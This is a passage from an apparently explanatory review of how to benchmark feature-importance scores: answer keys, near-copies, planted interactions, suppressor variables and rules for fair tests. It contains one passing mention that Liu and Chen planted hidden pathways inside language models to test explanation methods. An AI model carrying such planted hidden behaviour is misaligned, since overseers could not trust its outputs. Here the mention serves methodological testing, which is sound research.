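Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define their keys before comparing anything and pair each one with a matching estimator. They illustrate the differences with a target that equals Z·W plus noise, where Z and W are independent and Q is an unused proxy for Z. At a correlation of 0.9 between Q and Z, their definitions give:

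| Answer key | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target's formula need it? | yes | yes | no |
| Standalone information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique information | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared information | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Q receives Shapley credit because it helps predict the product when W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that this credit is not an error.

Their simulation compares two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a linear method. Its 48 scenarios combine four target formulas, two sample sizes, two feature counts (10 and 50) and three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9). Some features are proxies that the formula doesn't use, and others come in pairs whose average enters the formula.

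Which learners did better depended on the key. For standalone information on a nonlinear target, the foundation models identified the important features with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for the boosted trees. Some of that gap may come from the boosted trees' settings, which were tuned on all the features and then reused for single-feature models. For shared information, neither type of learner was consistently better. For unique information, the foundation models usually ranked features better, but in one difficult scenario the boosted trees averaged 0.75 on identifying the important features, while the foundation models scored about 0.67 and 0.57.

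Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also tested whether each estimator's top features were the ones in the formula. Conditional Shapley estimates had accuracies of about 0.98 for both foundation models on the nonlinear target. On the base model, the same test would select x1 and x2 but miss x3. One reason for the difference is that every coefficient in the simulation is 1. In its linear version, at a correlation of 0.9, the correct Shapley importance of a proxy is 0.405, and every feature in the formula has at least 0.475, so an unused proxy cannot outrank a used feature. It can when some used features are weak.

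Because these keys describe the data, the benchmark counts a score as wrong even when it correctly shows that a learner relies on a proxy.

### A stress test with near-copies

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a designated original feature as the answer key. Its score, also called MCIR, compares each feature with a small group of features that correlate strongly with it. The score is 2U / (2U + H), where U is the information the feature adds about the model's output beyond that group, and H is the information in the group alone. It is zero when the group makes the feature redundant.

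They added noisy copies of the strongest feature to simulated household electricity data and explained random forests with MCIR, permutation importance and TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models. The table gives the share of total importance that stayed on the original column.

| Copies added | MCIR | Permutation importance | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
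| 8 | 50.9% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

With 32 copies, permutation importance and TreeSHAP reversed more pairs of the original features than they kept in order, while MCIR's ranking did not change. The results were similar with eight copies on smartphone-sensor data.

The falling shares are errors only if the forest kept relying on the original column. TreeSHAP gives credit only to features the trees split on, so the forests must have used the copies too, but the test doesn't check how much they relied on each one. If a linear model spreads the coefficient 2 evenly over an original and eight near-copies, each coefficient is 2/9, and the original's permutation score falls from 8 to about 0.1. That score is correct for the model, but it would look like a severe failure under this key.

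MCIR's success in keeping credit on the original also depends on which column is chosen as the original, the comparison groups and the tie-breaking rule. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and that MCIR cannot identify which of several identical columns came first. The strength of the correlation is uncertain as well. They report correlations of 0.98 to 0.995, which would need noise with 10 to 20 per cent of the feature's standard deviation, but the noise they describe has 2 per cent and would give about 0.9998.

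In another of their experiments, changing the criterion reversed the order of the methods. The data had four features that determined the output, along with correlated proxies and noise. The experimenters recorded how many of the four each method ranked in its top four, how much credit it gave to proxies, and how much accuracy fell as they deleted features, starting with the highest ranked.

| Method | Share of the four found | Credit to proxies | Loss of accuracy under deletion |
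|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.83 | 1.3% | 0.66 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.78 | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| Shapley shares of variance | 0.38 | 66.1% | 0.68 |

The Shapley shares did worst at finding the four features and best on the deletion test, though they beat MCIR on that test by only a small margin compared with the variation between runs. Some of the estimated shares were negative, which is impossible for the true shares, so part of the credit they gave to proxies may be estimation error. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the disagreement does not show that any one measure is intrinsically correct.

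### A planted interaction

A key can also be a pair of features that act together. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, planted the formula x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, with x1 and x3 linked by a copula at a correlation of 0.8. The method had to give x3 and x4 the highest interaction score of any pair. It replaced features with values from either random rows or rows similar to the one being explained.

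Oh reports that marginal sampling recovered the pair more accurately. Conditional sampling put the right pair first in 79 per cent of cases for a random forest and 84 per cent for XGBoost. The published figures for marginal sampling, 89 and 91 per cent, are averages over seven formulas, so they do not show how large the difference was on this one.

Conditional sampling found the pair every time when Oh applied it to the formula itself, so the failures arose only with trained models. There are two likely explanations. For the true formula, the interaction score averages 5·(x3 − x3′)·(x4 − x4′), where x3′ and x4′ are the replacement values. Conditional draws tend to keep x3′ close to x3, which shrinks the score, so small irregularities in the fitted model can exceed it more easily. The forest may also have learned a real interaction between x1 and x4, because x1 is a good substitute for x3.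 Reporting that interaction would count as an error under the key, even though it would describe the forest correctly.

By contrast, when x2 was almost identical to x1, Oh found that the method labelled x2 inactive in 72 per cent of XGBoost's predictions. Oh attributes this to the model relying mainly on one copy. An answer key that expects copies to share the credit would therefore fit only some learners.

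### Should a feature that only cancels noise count as important?

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues argue that the answer key should be based on statistical association with the target, so a feature with no such association should never be called important, even if the model uses it. Such a feature can still improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature, and statisticians then call it a suppressor variable.

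In the simplest form of their two-feature example, x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the same noise, and the target is the signal. The model x1 − x2 predicts the target perfectly, although x2 is independent of the target. For example, a skin thermometer might respond to both fever and room temperature, while a wall thermometer responds only to room temperature. Subtracting the wall reading improves the estimate of fever, although room temperature doesn't indicate whether the patient is ill.

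If the signal and the noise each have variance 1, the scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley values (variance of credits) | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values (shares of variance) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the target explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |

All four standard scores credit the suppressor, x2, so respecting the correlation does not avoid the problem. Conditional Shapley values credit x2 because it adds information once x1 is known. The best prediction from x1 alone leaves half the target's variance unexplained.

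The usual reply is that this key reflects the data instead of the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' definition supports that reply, since they want an explanation to describe how the model reached its prediction, whatever relationships it has learned. If the wall thermometer fails and sends unrelated readings, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, so an engineer who had been told that x2 was unimportant would have been misinformed.

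Haufe and Wilming are right that importance scores are often misread. A doctor who sees "room temperature" high on a list of important features may take it for a symptom or a cause. But the remedy is to report association separately, because a score that gives x2 zero cannot also show how much the model relies on it. Their rule also allows the opposite error of crediting a feature the model doesn't use, such as x2 in the base model, because it is associated with the target.

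### Rules for a fair test

A benchmark's designer should state the question the benchmark is meant to answer, and therefore its key, before naming the best score. Otherwise the designer can present a difference in definitions as a difference in quality, as the base model's table would allow. When comparing scores with different purposes, it is better to report every score against every key.

The designer should write the function by hand or verify which features a trained model uses. Otherwise the benchmark could penalize a score for describing the model correctly, as the near-copy test could with a forest. Shuffling a feature to see whether the model responds would be circular, since that is one of the scores being tested. For tree models, the designer can list the features on which the trees split, because a feature in no split is unused. For a neural network, the designer can hold all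 the weights leading out of a feature at zero during training. The rest of the network can then develop the irregularities of a trained model, while that feature is known to be unused.

The benchmark should vary the correlation from 0 to nearly 1 and report the measured values, because testing only one level can completely hide a disagreement between the scores. The table shows how the scores rank the base model's features.

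| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Marginal scores | Conditional permutation | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x3, x2 |
| 0.8 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x3, x2 | x1, x2, x3 |
| 0.9 | x1, x3, x2 | x3, x1, x2 | x1, x2, x3 |

A benchmark that compared only rankings at a correlation of 0.5 would find no difference between the scores. Correlations close to 1 also reveal methods that magnify small estimation errors, such as proportional marginal effects.

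At least one unused feature should correlate with a used one. If all the unused features are independent noise, all four scores correctly give them zero (apart from sampling error), and the credit that conditional Shapley values give to x2 never appears. The model should also include a weak used feature like x3, so that an unused correlate can outrank it. A suppressor would also be useful because the model uses it even though it has little or no association with the target on its own.

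A benchmark should include some models that behave differently away from the data. If every model is linear, impossible inputs cannot make marginal scores wrong, and a designer might conclude that such inputs are harmless. The modified model shows that they can be harmful, as do the forests that Hooker and Mentch trained and the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted inside language models. As in tests on internal features, the answer key for the modified model needs a separate entry for each kind of replacement. For x2, the entries are about 0.08 with conditional draws and 3.9 with shuffling.

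Finally, a benchmark should report how far the perturbed inputs lie from the data. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a convenient measure of how unusual a row is, because it accounts for correlation. It averages 3 on the original rows of the planted data. After x1 is shuffled, it averages about 6.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 101 at 0.99. For conditional scores, the same average would help detect a sampler that does not preserve the correlation.

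Liu and Chen's pronoun test showed that a designer cannot tell from the distance alone whether the model's output at a perturbed input is misleading. The designer also has to compare the model's outputs on perturbed rows with a known function. Running each method on both the formula and the trained models, as Oh does, helps because an error that appears only with the trained models cannot come from the sampling method alone.
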